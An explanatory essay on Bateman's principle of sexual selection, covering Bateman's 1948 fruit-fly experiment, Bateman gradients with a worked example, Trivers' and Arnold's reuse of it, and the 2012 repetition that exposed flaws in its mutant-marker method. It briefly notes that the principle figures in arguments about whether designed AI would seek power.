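# Bateman's principle and the evidence on sexual selection in males and females

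## What Bateman's principle says and how it is measured

In evolutionary biology, Bateman's principle holds that a male's number of offspring depends more on his number of mates than a female's does, so selection favors competing for mates mainly in males. The geneticist Angus John Bateman proposed it in 1948 after an experiment with fruit flies. Biologists still disagree about that experiment and about how widely the principle applies.

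The principle also sits in the middle of a longer inference, which runs from eggs and sperm to the drive for power:

1. Females make few eggs and males make many sperm, so eggs are scarcer than sperm.
2. A male therefore gains more offspring from an extra mate than a female does.
3. Males therefore vary more than females in how many offspring they leave.
4. Selection therefore favoured dominance seeking in males, that is, behaviour aimed at rank or control over others of the same group.
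5. Such drives are therefore products of evolution, and an intelligence that people design need not have them.

The last step matters for judging whether advanced AI systems would seek power unprompted. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), and the researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, use versions of it to argue that such systems would not.

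Every "therefore" in the list is a claim of its own, and evidence for one need not support the next.

### Darwin's eager males

Sexual selection is selection that arises from differences in success at obtaining mates or fertilisations. Shuker and Kvarnemo (2021), in *The definition of sexual selection*, add that this success must be nonrandom, meaning associated with a trait, because chance differences alone do not cause selection. They also require that the animals compete for eggs or sperm. If animals compete for the food or territory that a mate provides, Shuker and Kvarnemo class the resulting selection as natural selection.

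They also list six ways in which animals can compete. Animals may race to find mates first, outlast one another through a long breeding season, fight, or display to a choosy partner. After mating, sperm from different males may compete for the same eggs, and a female's body may favour some sperm over others. Fighting leads most directly to dominance. A male that is better at finding females by smell can father just as many young without outranking any other male, which matters for the fourth step of the inference.

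Charles Darwin introduced the idea of sexual selection in 1859 as a struggle between males for females. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he widened it to any advantage in reproduction that some individuals have over others of their own sex, but he still described males as typically eager and females as "coy". Fromonteil, Marie-Orleach and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry*, point to exceptions he knew of, such as birds whose females court and whose males choose.

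Darwin attributed males' eagerness to mate to the fact that sperm are smaller than eggs and easier to move, so the male does the travelling. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* (Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009) calls this explanation erroneous and credits Bateman with the first compelling one. Ease of transport might explain which sex goes looking for mates, but not why the searchers fight each other or court every female they meet. Explaining that requires knowing how many more offspring each sex gains from an additional mate.

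### From eggs and sperm to the value of a mate

Anisogamy is the difference in size and number between the two kinds of gametes, eggs (few, large) and sperm (many, small). Biologists use it to define the sexes, with the female being the sex that makes the larger gametes. The first step of the inference is therefore nearly true by definition.

The second step is not. Bateman asserted in a short verbal passage that the difference in gamete numbers was the primary cause of competition among males, and he gave no mathematics for it. Lehtonen (2022), in *Bateman gradients from first principles*, supplied some. The simplest of the models there concerns animals that pair off and release their gametes into a nest. One unusual individual manages to attract several partners to its nest, and the question is how many more fertilisations it gets. If the nest holds Nx gametes of one type and Ny of the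 other, the number of fertilisations is

f = Nx · Ny · (e^(a·Nx) − e^(a·Ny)) / (Nx · e^(a·Nx) − Ny · e^(a·Ny))

where a stands for the efficiency of fertilisation. The formula treats the two types alike, and x and y can change places without altering the result. So any difference between the sexes that comes out of this model has to come from the gamete numbers that go in.

When fertilisation is efficient, the number of fertilisations, f, is very close to the number of eggs or the number of sperm, whichever is smaller. Suppose a female makes 10 eggs and a male makes 10,000 sperm. A female who attracts three males has 10 eggs and 30,000 sperm in her nest and gets about 10 fertilisations, the same as with one male. A male who attracts three females has 30 eggs in his nest and gets about 30 fertilisations. This difference is Bateman's asymmetry, and it arises without any assumption about eagerness,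 coyness or care of the young.

The male advantage from extra mates weakens when fertilisation is inefficient. If most gametes never meet a partner, f is roughly a · Nx · Ny, and tripling the number of partners roughly triples the fertilisations for either sex. Lehtonen also found that the advantage shrinks, but does not vanish, when everyone in the population mates with several partners. In a further model, where fertilisation happens inside the female, the asymmetry can even reverse, because a female who takes more mates raises the concentration of sperm around her eggs, while a male who takes more mates spreads his sperm more thinly. The reversal requires both inefficient fertilisation and a fairly small difference in gamete numbers, a combination that may be rare in nature. On this evidence, males gain more than females from extra mates under fairly general conditions, but this does not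 follow from the definition of the sexes alone.

The biologist Robert Trivers later extended Bateman's reasoning beyond gametes to include feeding and protecting the young. As Brown and colleagues summarise the argument, the sex that invests more, usually the female, becomes a limited resource for which the other sex competes. The same logic predicts that females will compete harder in species where males do most of the caring.

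### Three principles and their measures

Bateman's paper contained three claims, which the biologist Stevan Arnold later separated and which now go by the name of Bateman's principles:

- Males vary more than females in number of offspring.
- Males vary more than females in number of mates.
- Offspring number rises more steeply with mate number in males than in females.

The singular "Bateman's principle" usually means the claim about steepness, which Brown and colleagues regard as the key to where sexual selection can act. Unequal variances alone are weak evidence of sexual selection, since males may vary more simply because mating is random and the sexes need different lengths of time before they can mate again.

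Each claim has a standard measure. Here, mating success is the number of mates an individual has, and reproductive success is the number of offspring it has, counted at a stated stage such as hatching or adulthood.

The opportunity for selection, I, measures variation in offspring number:

I = variance in reproductive success / (mean reproductive success)²

The opportunity for sexual selection, Is, does the same for mates:

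Is = variance in mating success / (mean mating success)²

The Bateman gradient, β, is the slope of the straight line that best fits reproductive success against mating success:

β = covariance of mating success and reproductive success / variance in mating success

The raw gradient is the number of extra offspring associated with one more mate. Raw gradients are hard to compare across species, because 30 extra young would be many for a bird but very few for a cod. Researchers therefore divide each individual's number of mates and number of offspring by the averages for its sex before fitting the line, which gives a relative gradient. Multiplying the raw gradient by mean mating success and dividing by mean reproductive success gives the same result. A relative gradient of 1 means that animals with 10% more mates than average tend to have 10% more offspring than average, while 0 means that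 extra mates are not associated with extra offspring.

### A worked example

Take a closed group of three males and three females.

| Individual | Mates | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Male A | 0 | 0 |
| Male B | 1 | 30 |
| Male C | 3 | 90 |
| Female D | 1 | 35 |
| Female E | 1 | 40 |
| Female F | 2 | 45 |

Male C mated with all three females (D, E and F), and male B mated only with F. B fathered 30 of F's 45 young. C fathered the other 15, all 35 of D's and all 40 of E's, for a total of 90.

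The males average 40 offspring, with deviations of −40, −10 and +50. The squared deviations sum to 4,200, and dividing by three gives a variance of 1,400. Dividing the variance by the squared mean, 1,600, gives an I of 0.875. The males average 4/3 mates with a variance of 1.556, so Is is 1.556 / 1.778, also 0.875. The covariance of mates and offspring is 46.67, so the raw gradient is 46.67 / 1.556, or 30 offspring per mate. Multiplying this by the mean number of mates (4/3) and dividing by the mean number of offspring (40) gives a relative gradient of 1.0.

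The females also average 40 offspring and 4/3 mates, but they vary much less. Their variance is 16.67 in offspring and 0.222 in mates, and the covariance between the two is 1.667.

| Measure | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection (I) | 0.875 | 0.010 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Raw Bateman gradient | 30 | 7.5 |
| Relative Bateman gradient | 1.0 | 0.25 |

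All three of Bateman's principles hold in this group. The female gradient is nevertheless above zero, so a steeper slope in males is quite compatible with some gain for females. (The variances here are sums of squares divided by the number of animals. Many statistics programs divide by one less than that number, which would raise I for the males to 1.31 and leave the gradients as they are.)

### What the numbers can and cannot show

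*Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom* (Janicke, Häderer and colleagues, 2016) uses I and Is to compare the sexes, but stresses that they give upper limits to selection, not its actual strength. If the three males had drawn lots for their mates, Is would still be 0.875, even though no trait would have affected their mating success. Chance can also distort comparisons between groups. *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* (McDonald, Edmunds and colleagues, 2025) points out that Is can be higher where males outnumber females, even if every mating is random.

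The Bateman gradient is closer to Bateman's idea, since it shows how offspring number changes with mate number, but it doesn't measure how hard mates are to get. If every male easily found three females, males would have nothing to compete over, however steep the slope. Some researchers therefore multiply the relative gradient by the square root of Is. The product, known as the Jones index, is the maximum strength of sexual selection on any trait that helps an animal win mates. In the example it is about 0.94 for males and 0.09 for females, a wider gap than the one between the gradients. Neither the gradient nor the index covers what happens after mating, when sperm from several males may compete inside one female.

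A more serious weakness is that the gradient is usually a correlation. Female F had two mates and the most offspring. The second mate may have helped her, or she may have been the largest female, and her size may have both allowed her to lay the most eggs and attracted a second male. Fromonteil and colleagues consider this problem particularly troublesome for females, because males of many species prefer fertile partners. It also affects males. A dominant male may win both more mates and more fertile ones, in which case the slope for males overstates how much additional mates increase their offspring. *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients* (Sanghvi, Henshaw and colleagues, 2025) notes that few studies have changed the number of mates by experiment. Most rely on existing variation, so a third factor such as size or dominance may partly explain their slopes.

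The straight line is also a simplification. Arnold distinguished four shapes the relation can take: offspring number may rise steadily with each mate, stop rising after the first, rise by less with each additional mate, or peak at an intermediate number of mates and then fall. Brown and colleagues note that biologists have found all four in both sexes.

Animals that never mate can strongly affect the slope of the line because they have no offspring. Adding a fourth female with no mates and no young to the example raises the relative gradient for females from 0.25 to 0.75, although D, E and F have the same numbers of mates and young as before. The higher figure mostly reflects the value of mating at all, and the lower one the value of an additional mate, which is what Bateman's principle is about. Fromonteil and colleagues advise calculating the gradient both with and without the unmated animals.

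Researchers count mates in two ways. They can watch for copulations, which is laborious and sometimes impossible, or they can establish the parentage of the young and count the partners with whom an individual shares offspring. Bateman used parentage, as did two thirds of the estimates that Janicke and colleagues collected. This method misses every mating that produced no young. It also makes the number of recorded mates depend partly on the number of offspring, because an animal with one surviving offspring can have only one recorded mate, however many it had. Fromonteil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which parentage gave steeper gradients in both sexes than observed copulations did.

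Such data can be checked without statistics, because in a closed group males and females must have the same total number of offspring and of mates. Every offspring has one mother and one father, and every pairing adds one mate to a male's count and one to a female's. In the example, each sex has 120 offspring and 4 pairings. Sanghvi and colleagues call the rule for offspring Fisher's condition. Males in their simulations had eight mates on average, so to meet this condition without sperm competition, the researchers set the average share of eggs that a female gave each male at one eighth.

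Therefore, when there are equal numbers of males and females, males cannot have more mates on average than females, but their number of mates can vary more. Also, if a table shows more offspring for the fathers in a closed group than for the mothers, there must be a counting error. Later readers found an error in Bateman's own figures this way.

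## Bateman's fruit-fly experiment of 1948

Bateman published his experiment as *Intra-sexual selection in Drosophila* in the journal *Heredity*. He was then at the John Innes Horticultural Institution in Merton, Surrey. He wanted to know why males are the ones that compete for mates, whatever the mating system. Harems explain rivalry among males, since a male that keeps several females leaves other males with none. But Darwin had also reported eager males and choosy females in species that live in pairs, so Bateman looked for a cause that did not depend on the mating system.

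Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty (2020), in *Bateman's Data*, trace Bateman's way of measuring selection to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" states that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Selection can be stronger among males if some leave many young and others none than if all leave the same number. Bateman therefore predicted that males would vary more than females in their numbers of mates and offspring. This prediction follows only loosely from the theorem, because Bateman measured variance from all causes, including luck, rather than genetic variance alone.

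### Marked flies in milk bottles

Bateman kept virgin *Drosophila melanogaster* flies in small milk bottles for three or four days, with three males and three females or five of each in a bottle. Each fly could mate with several others. Bateman recorded no observations of their behaviour in the paper or his laboratory notes, and worked out which flies had mated with each other from the appearance of their offspring.

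For this he needed parents that passed on a visible sign of themselves, and he bred them from ten mutant strains. A Plum fly has brown eyes, a Curly fly has wings that curl upward, a Stubble fly has short, thick bristles, and a Microcephalous fly has very small eyes or none. The mutations are dominant, which means that one copy of the gene is enough to produce the trait. Each parent carried one copy of its marker gene and one normal copy, and no two parents in a bottle had the same marker. A parent hands on one of its two copies at random, so half of its young should show its marker. The young of any one pair should then fall into four groups of equal size:

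| Markers on the young fly | Expected share | What Bateman learned |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's and father's | 1/4 | Both parents, and so that the two had mated |
| Mother's only | 1/4 | The mother |
| Father's only | 1/4 | The father |
| Neither | 1/4 | Nothing |

Bateman could therefore identify at least one parent for three quarters of the offspring. But he could tell which male had mated with which female only from the double mutants, which carried a marker from each parent. The method assumes that flies survive equally well whatever markers they carry, which later turned out to be false.

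### Six series of bottles

The experiment comprised 64 bottles in six series, which Bateman treated as separate experiments. Snyder and Gowaty (2007), in *A Reappraisal of Bateman's Classic Study of Intrasexual Selection*, reconstructed the design from his paper:

| Series | Bottles | Flies of each sex per bottle | Days | Age at start | Breeding of the flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1, 3 and 6 days, mixed within a bottle | Ordinary laboratory cultures |
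| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1, 3 or 6 days, the same within a bottle | Ordinary laboratory cultures |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 | As in series 2 | Ordinary laboratory cultures |
| 4 | 17 | 3 | 3 | As in series 2 | Crossed to an inbred strain for 3 generations |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | As in series 2 | The same for 6 generations, then crossed to another strain |
| 6 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 3 days | The same for 15 generations, then crossed to another strain |

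Bateman seems to have reduced the number of flies of each sex from five to three because some of the mutants were hard to tell apart. The crosses in series 4 to 6 served to remove inherited differences other than the markers. In those series he also swapped the markers between the sexes in about half the bottles, so that a mutation that weakened flies would not affect only one sex. Counting the swapped and unswapped bottles separately gives nine groups in all.

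Some of these choices create problems for the results. Snyder and Gowaty object that the crosses left the flies of each sex nearly identical, apart from the markers and the chromosome regions around them. That uniformity is good practice in a study of fertility but a drawback in a study of sexual selection, which needs males that differ from one another.

Some of the difference between the sexes in number of mates may also come from putting immature females together with mature males. According to Snyder and Gowaty, males of this species can breed at one day old, while females mature at about four days. A female put into a bottle on her first day of adult life would mature just as the three-day trial ended, and would hardly have had time for a second mate.

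### Reading one bottle

Bateman printed the full count for one bottle as an example. The bottle produced 459 adult offspring, of which 86 were double mutants. He laid out the results in a grid, with a column for each mother's marker and a row for each father's.

Suppose a bottle contains a Plum female and a Curly male. A young fly with both brown eyes and curled wings is recorded in the cell where the Plum column crosses the Curly row, and one such fly is enough to prove that the two mated. The number of cells containing any flies in the Plum female's column gives her number of mates, and the same count along the Curly male's row gives his.

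The mother's offspring count is the number of young with brown eyes, whether or not they also show a father's marker. Bateman knew that this would count only about half of her offspring, since the other half would inherit her normal gene. The undercount matters little as long as the same fraction is missing for every parent.

The count of mates is less reliable. If each of a pair's young has a one in four chance of being a double mutant, a pair with four young has a (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, chance of producing none, in which case their mating goes undetected. With ten young, the chance drops to about 6%. Flies with more young were therefore more likely to have all their mates counted, which steepens the gradient in both sexes. The sample bottle also contained only 86 double mutants among 459 flies, when a quarter would be about 115. Snyder and Gowaty took this shortage as a warning about the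 whole method.

The scheme also explains why Bateman counted different numbers of offspring for mothers and fathers, although the two totals must be equal in a closed group. He credited a fly with only one parent's marker to that parent alone, so the totals could differ. Snyder and Gowaty found that males had the higher average number of offspring in six of the nine groups. Variance tends to rise with the average, so the miscount may have made males look more variable than they were.

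### What Bateman found

Reproductive success varied more among males than among females, with the male variance between 1.6 and 8.1 times the female variance, depending on the group of flies. Bateman could identify no offspring for 21% of the males and 4% of the females. The most successful males had nearly three times as many offspring as the most successful female.

These contrasts are large, but the statistical support for the difference in number of mates is weak. Bateman did not test it for significance. When Snyder and Gowaty recalculated the variances from his published table, they found a significant difference between the sexes in only two of the nine groups. Several later researchers have also asked whether chance could explain Bateman's figures.

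Bateman himself put more weight on the relation between mates and offspring. He called the higher variance in males' number of mates a "sign" of selection among males, and the stronger correlation between mates and offspring its "cause". To show the correlation he drew two graphs, one for series 1 to 4 and another for series 5 and 6. Both use a relative scale on which flies with one mate score 1:

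| | 1 mate | 2 mates | 3 mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, series 1 to 4 | 1 | 1.76 | 3.83 |
| Females, series 1 to 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| Males, series 5 and 6 | 1 | 1.70 | 2.77 |
| Females, series 5 and 6 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

A female with three mates had more than twice as many offspring as a female with one in series 1 to 4, but about the same number in series 5 and 6. A straight line through the three points, without weighting them by the number of flies, rises by 0.59 per mate for females and 1.42 for males in series 1 to 4, and by 0.05 and 0.89 in series 5 and 6. The male slope is steeper in both graphs, as Bateman's principle requires, but only series 5 and 6 suggest that females gain almost nothing from further mates.

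Bateman justified the split by writing that series 5 and 6 "differed somewhat from the rest". Only these flies had gone through the final cross to another strain, which restored some of the genetic variety lost to inbreeding. But series 4 had also gone through crosses to an inbred strain, and Bateman grouped it with the ordinary cultures of series 1 to 3. Trial length does not explain the grouping either, since series 3 and 5 ran for four days and the others for three.

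It is hard to say which graph better represents females. Series 1 to 4 cover 40 of the 64 bottles, but their females were of different ages, and age strongly affected how many offspring they had. In Bateman's analysis of one set of flies, the mean square for age (a measure of how strongly age affected offspring number) was 424.6 in females and 20.5 in males. An older female could both mate more often and lay more eggs, so age may explain part of the female gain in series 1 to 4.

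Series 6, which supplied 16 of the 24 bottles for the other graph, avoids that problem because all its flies were three days old. But if females mature at four days, these females were too young to breed on the first of their three days in the bottle. Female fruit flies also store sperm, so one mating can supply them for several days, and a trial this short would miss any benefit that a second mate brings later in life. Neither graph establishes how much females gain from extra mates or supports the stronger claim that extra mates are useless to them in general.

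### From one fly to nearly all animals and plants

Bateman explained his results by the scarcity of eggs relative to sperm, an explanation that is not specific to fruit flies. He concluded that selection should be stronger among males than among females in "all but a few very primitive organisms", including plants as well as animals. He also made an exception for monogamous species with equal numbers of males and females.

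Bateman extended the claim to behaviour. As Brown and colleagues quote him, selection should favour "undiscriminating eagerness" in males and "discriminating passivity" in females. He thought the difference might persist "as a relic" even in a species that had become monogamous, such as man.

Bateman's experiment could not establish that males are eager and females passive in nearly all species. He had data on only one species, and he did not record how his flies behaved. A male with no identified offspring may have courted every female in the bottle and been refused, or he may have courted none. The generalisation depends on the argument about eggs and sperm, which the fly experiment illustrates. Janicke (2024), in *Anisogamy and the Darwin–Bateman paradigm*, takes roughly this view. He considers Bateman's claim about nearly all species too broad, but defends the core idea that a surplus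 of male gametes makes males generally more prone to compete.

Bateman's remark about humans is even weaker. He assumed that an inherited tendency would outlast the conditions that favoured it, but offered no evidence that it had.

### Trivers and the revival of the paper

For more than twenty years, few biologists paid attention to the paper. Snyder and Gowaty count 15 citations before the rise of sociobiology, the study of the evolutionary basis of social behaviour, and nearly a thousand after. Geoffrey Parker drew on Bateman in 1970 for his work on competition between sperm. Two years later, Trivers (1972) made the fly experiment the starting point of a general theory in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*.

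Trivers reported that a second copulation added little or nothing to a female's number of offspring, and that a third added nothing. This fits series 5 and 6 but not series 1 to 4, where females with two mates had 42% more offspring than females with one, and females with three had still more. Trivers did not mention that there were two graphs. He also described the method as putting five males with five females, which Bateman did only in series 1 and 2, so his summary combines the design of those series with the results of series 5 and 6. Tang Martinez (2017) points out that the famous graph rests on fewer experiments than the one readers largely ignored.

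The summary departs from the experiment in other ways. Trivers wrote of the number of copulations, but Bateman had counted partners and could not tell whether a pair had mated once or five times. Trivers also wrote that the unsuccessful females were apparently courted as vigorously as the others, that the unsuccessful males were keen to mate but were not accepted, and that most females had no interest in mating more than once or twice. Bateman had reported no observations of courtship. Readers who knew the experiment only through Trivers would have thought it showed directly that males were eager and females reluctant.

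Trivers expected the difference between the sexes to be even greater in the wild, where a male can meet more than five females. He cited field studies of dragonflies, baboons, elephant seals, grouse and other animals in support. Good data on the offspring of wild males were scarce, so to use these studies he had to assume that a male's reproductive success depends on his number of copulations. That assumption is close to the claim Bateman set out to test, so the field studies could not independently confirm that claim.

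Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and reduces what the parent can invest in others. Making an egg and guarding a nest both count, but fighting a rival does not, because it usually does nothing for the young. The sex that invests more in each offspring becomes scarcer as mates, and a member of the other sex can gain by contributing a little to the broods of several partners.

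On this account, the sex that produces sperm need not be the one that competes for mates. In phalaropes, a group of shorebirds, the female's investment ends when she lays the eggs, and the male broods them and cares for the chicks. Trivers noted that females in such birds tend to be larger, brighter and more aggressive than males, and to fight over them. He admitted that nobody had yet measured the relative investment of the two sexes in these species. If the pattern holds, Bateman's argument from gametes alone would not predict it.

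### Arnold and the three principles

Arnold turned Bateman's conclusions into general quantities. In 1980 he and the biologist Michael Wade developed the use of variance in reproductive success to measure how much selection is possible. In 1994 he separated Bateman's conclusions into the three principles, and he and Duvall made the slope of number of offspring against number of mates a standard measure of sexual selection. Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012), in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, observe that citations of Bateman rose again after Arnold named the principles.

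Separating the claims is useful because one can be true when another is false. If some males have many mates and others have none, but extra mates bring no extra offspring, the variance in number of mates does not produce sexual selection.

The wording of the third principle has varied, however. Snyder and Gowaty cite Arnold for the claim that the slope is greater in the sex under stronger sexual selection. That version doesn't specify which sex, so it can also apply to the phalaropes. *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* gives the third principle as reproductive success increasing with number of mates for males "but not for females". Bateman himself concluded that the correlation was stronger in males. Only the comparative wording agrees with both of his graphs, and under the absolute wording, any species in which females gain from a second mate would refute the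 principle.

Dewsbury (2005), in *The Darwin-Bateman Paradigm in Historical Context*, used the term "Darwin-Bateman Paradigm" for the ideas that males vary more in reproductive success, that they gain more from repeated matings, and that they are generally eager while females are more discriminating. The claim about eagerness comes more from Darwin and Trivers than from Bateman's measurements. Dewsbury's definition left out the difference between eggs and sperm, which Bateman had regarded as the primary cause. Other biologists added it later.

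## The 2012 repetition and the missing offspring

To count mates, Bateman needed double mutants, the offspring with a marker from each parent, to survive to adulthood. He acknowledged this assumption, writing that his method worked "assuming the complete viability of all the marker genes". But seven of his ten mutations kill a fly that inherits two copies. No offspring in his experiment could inherit two copies of the same marker, but it could inherit two different ones. A fly with tiny eyes from its mother and missing hairs from its father might well be weaker than a fly with only one of these defects. Snyder and Gowaty suspected in 2007 that such flies often died before Bateman could count them, which would have hidden some of the matings.

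### Why mating success cannot disturb the quarters

Mendel's rules of inheritance offer a way to check for such deaths. A Punnett square, a grid of the genes that each parent can pass on, shows the expected young of a Plum female and a Curly male:

| | Curly gene from father | Normal gene from father |
|---|---|---|
| Plum gene from mother | Both markers: 1/4 | Mother's marker only: 1/4 |
| Normal gene from mother | Father's marker only: 1/4 | Neither marker: 1/4 |

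Every pair in a bottle has a square like this one. If a male fathers 400 young with one female and 200 with another, the first brood adds 100 to each class and the second adds 50, so each class holds 150 of the 600. A male that doesn't mate adds nothing to any class. The bottle's total will therefore split into quarters, apart from random variation, however unequal the matings are and whether choice, fighting or luck made them so.

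Deaths can shift the classes away from one quarter each because they may be more common in one class than in the others. If 40 of the 100 double mutants in the first brood die as larvae, 360 young remain, of which 60 (17%) are double mutants and 100 (28%) belong to each of the other classes. A shortage of double mutants across many bottles therefore suggests that some died or that someone misread their markers.

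### Forty-six bottles

Gowaty and colleagues repeated the experiment between April and September 2007 and published the results in 2012. They obtained nine of Bateman's ten mutants from laboratory stocks and replaced the tenth, which seems no longer to exist, with another wing mutation. They copied only his series 1 to 3, whose flies are the easiest to breed, and ran the 23 bottles of those series twice. The 46 bottles held 166 males and 166 females, which produced 8,093 adult offspring:

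| Markers on the young fly | Expected | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's and father's | 2,023 | 1,247 | 15% |
| Mother's only | 2,023 | 2,102 | 26% |
| Father's only | 2,023 | 2,401 | 30% |
| Neither | 2,023 | 2,343 | 29% |

Double mutants made up less than a quarter of the offspring in all 46 bottles, and less than 20% in 44 of them. If the markers were harmless, each bottle would be about equally likely to fall above or below a quarter, so 46 shortfalls would be about as unlikely as 46 coin tosses all coming up heads.

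In HuffPost's *Sex Science*, Gowaty puts the number of missing double mutants at almost 800. That figure is probably too low, because the expected numbers come from the flies that survived. If all the flies without markers survived, each class started with at least 2,343 flies, and about 1,100 double mutants are missing.

The counts of parents failed a second check. By Bateman's method, 3,646 of the young (45%) had an identifiable father and 3,350 (41%) an identifiable mother. Both figures should be close to half. Fathers in a closed bottle cannot have more offspring than mothers, so the surplus of about 300 means the count is wrong. Missing double mutants cannot explain the surplus, since each would have counted once for its mother and once for its father. The surplus must come from flies with a single visible marker. Either fewer flies with only a mother's marker survived than flies with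 only a father's, or the researchers mistook some double mutants for flies with only a father's marker.

The markers a parent carried predict the surplus better than the parent's sex does. In the 23 bottles of the first run, males carried Bar (narrow eyes), Curly and Microcephalous, and 1,595 offspring had an identified father while 1,366 had an identified mother. In nine bottles of the second run, females carried those three markers, and more offspring had an identified mother (615) than an identified father (532). Bateman's sample bottle had a similar arrangement of markers, and it too had more offspring with an identified mother (224) than father (211).

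The mate counts were also wrong. Judged by double mutants alone, 43 males and 21 females had no mates. But 15 of these "mateless" males had a total of 245 offspring showing only the father's marker, and four of the females had a total of 17 showing only the mother's. Half of a male's marked young should also carry their mother's marker, so a male with 16 marked young, about the average for these 15, has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of having no double mutants among them. For a female with four marked young, the chance is 1 in 16, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation.

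Removing the flies that had clearly mated leaves 28 males and 17 females without mates. Those numbers may still be too high, because a fly whose marked young all died would look the same as one that never mated.

### Pairs without rivals

Gowaty and colleagues also paired single males with single females to rule out any effect of competition or mate choice. They tested 25 combinations of markers, with five pairs for each. Each pair spent three days together, then the researchers removed the male and moved the female to a fresh vial every day for eight days. These pairs produced 12,005 offspring, of which 20.3% were double mutants. The shortage was smaller than in the bottles but still present.

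The researchers suggest that the bottles did worse because several females laid eggs in the same place and their larvae competed for food and space. If so, the error in Bateman's method depends on crowding as well as on the markers.

The total hides large differences between combinations:

| Mother × father | Offspring | Both markers | Mother's only | Father's only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
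| Stubble × Bristle | 714 | 181 | 190 | 158 | 185 |
| Hairless × Microcephalous | 467 | 98 | 101 | 115 | 153 |
| Plum × Microcephalous | 257 | 30 | 64 | 85 | 78 |
| Hairy-wing × Bar | 368 | 113 | 13 | 135 | 107 |
| Moiré × Microcephalous | 539 | 0 | 128 | 266 | 145 |
| All 25 combinations | 12,005 | 2,440 | 2,676 | 3,453 | 3,436 |

The offspring of Stubble and Bristle parents were split nearly equally among those with both mutations, only the first, only the second, and neither, so the method can work for some pairs. But Plum and Microcephalous parents produced fewer than half the expected number of offspring with both mutations.

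The zero for Moiré and Microcephalous is almost certainly a reading error, not a sign that this combination was the deadliest. Moiré changes the colour of the eyes, and many flies with the Microcephalous gene have no eyes. The researchers could not recognise flies with both markers and recorded them as Microcephalous only, which is why that class is twice the size it should be. Without this combination, double mutants make up 21.3% of the remaining 11,466 offspring, still well short of a quarter.

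Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2013) concluded in *Mendel's law reveals fatal flaws in Bateman's 1948 study of mating* that flies with only their mother's marker also died more often than expected, and that Bateman's method therefore missed some matings and undercounted some mothers' offspring. The totals support this conclusion. Without the Moiré and Microcephalous pairs, flies with only a mother's marker were 77% as common as flies with no marker, and double mutants were 74% as common. Most of the shortage in these uncrowded vials may therefore come from the mothers' markers alone, and little from the combination of two markers.

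Females in the paired trials always carried the same five markers and males the other five, so the trials cannot separate the effect of the parent's sex from that of the marker. They therefore do not show that a marker does more harm when it comes from the mother. The nine bottles in which the surplus switched sides suggest that the markers caused the surplus.

Bateman could have run the same test before he started. A few dozen pairs would have shown him which markers to avoid.

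### Which way the errors push

Gowaty and colleagues published no variances or Bateman gradients from their bottles because they thought any such figure would be misleading. Their counts still give some idea of how the errors affect each of the three principles.

Counting more offspring for fathers than for mothers slightly exaggerates how much more males vary in number of offspring. If the method overcounted every male's offspring by 9% relative to females', as the overall totals suggest, the male variance would rise by about 18% relative to the female variance. With the larger surplus in the first 23 bottles, it would rise by about 36%. Bateman's male variances were 1.6 to 8.1 times the female ones, so a uniform miscount of this size could not have produced his result. Uneven deaths could exaggerate the difference further, because parents with harmful markers would seem to have few offspring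 and parents with harmless ones many, but the size of this effect can't be determined from these data.

The errors are most damaging to the claim about number of mates. Suppose three males each mate with the same three females, so every fly has three mates. One male is Hairless, and all his young that inherit both his marker and their mother's die. Bateman's method would give that male no mates, the other two males three each, and every female two. The males would falsely appear to vary a great deal in number of mates, and the females not at all. If a female carried the deadly marker instead, the false variation would appear among females.

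In the repetition, 15 males and four females were wrongly scored as mateless. Gowaty and colleagues argue that this imbalance inflates the variance among males and may create a difference between the sexes where there is none. In series 4 to 6 of the original experiment, however, Bateman swapped markers between the sexes, which should have spread the errors more evenly.

The errors bias the Bateman gradient in different directions. Gowaty suggests in the HuffPost article that Bateman may have found a weak effect of extra mates on females because he missed some of their offspring. That would explain the weak effect only if he missed a larger share of offspring for females with many mates than for females with one. His graphs set the score of flies with one mate at 1 within each sex, so missing the same share of every female's offspring would not change the female line.

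Harmful markers also steepen the line in both sexes, because a fly whose marked young die loses both recorded mates and recorded offspring. But if the male line included unmated flies, the 15 males with no recorded mates and 245 offspring would flatten it by raising its lower end. Together, these effects could increase or decrease the difference between the sexes.

### What follows for fruit flies

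*No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, published in 2012, has a title that is easy to misread. The repetition shows that Bateman's method cannot test his principles. It does not show that male and female fruit flies benefit equally from extra mates or vary equally in their success. That would require a reliable count of mates and offspring, and the paper's main argument is that the method does not provide one. The researchers accept that sexual selection, chance and the deaths of marked young may all have affected the results.

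Some readers went further. In December 2012, the writer Christopher Ryan shared a news item about the study and commented that the idea of randy males and choosy females might be wrong. Denim and Tweed's *The living rainbow* (2012) answered, "er, kinda", which seems about right. The result removes a famous piece of evidence for the idea, so anyone who believed it because of Bateman's flies should now be less sure, but it provides no evidence for the opposite view.

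The zoologist Zuleyma Tang Martinez, whom Gowaty and colleagues thank for comments on their work, wrote a commentary for the same journal, *Repetition of Bateman Challenges the Paradigm*. The repetition does challenge the claim that Bateman demonstrated the paradigm, but other data are needed to determine whether the paradigm is wrong.

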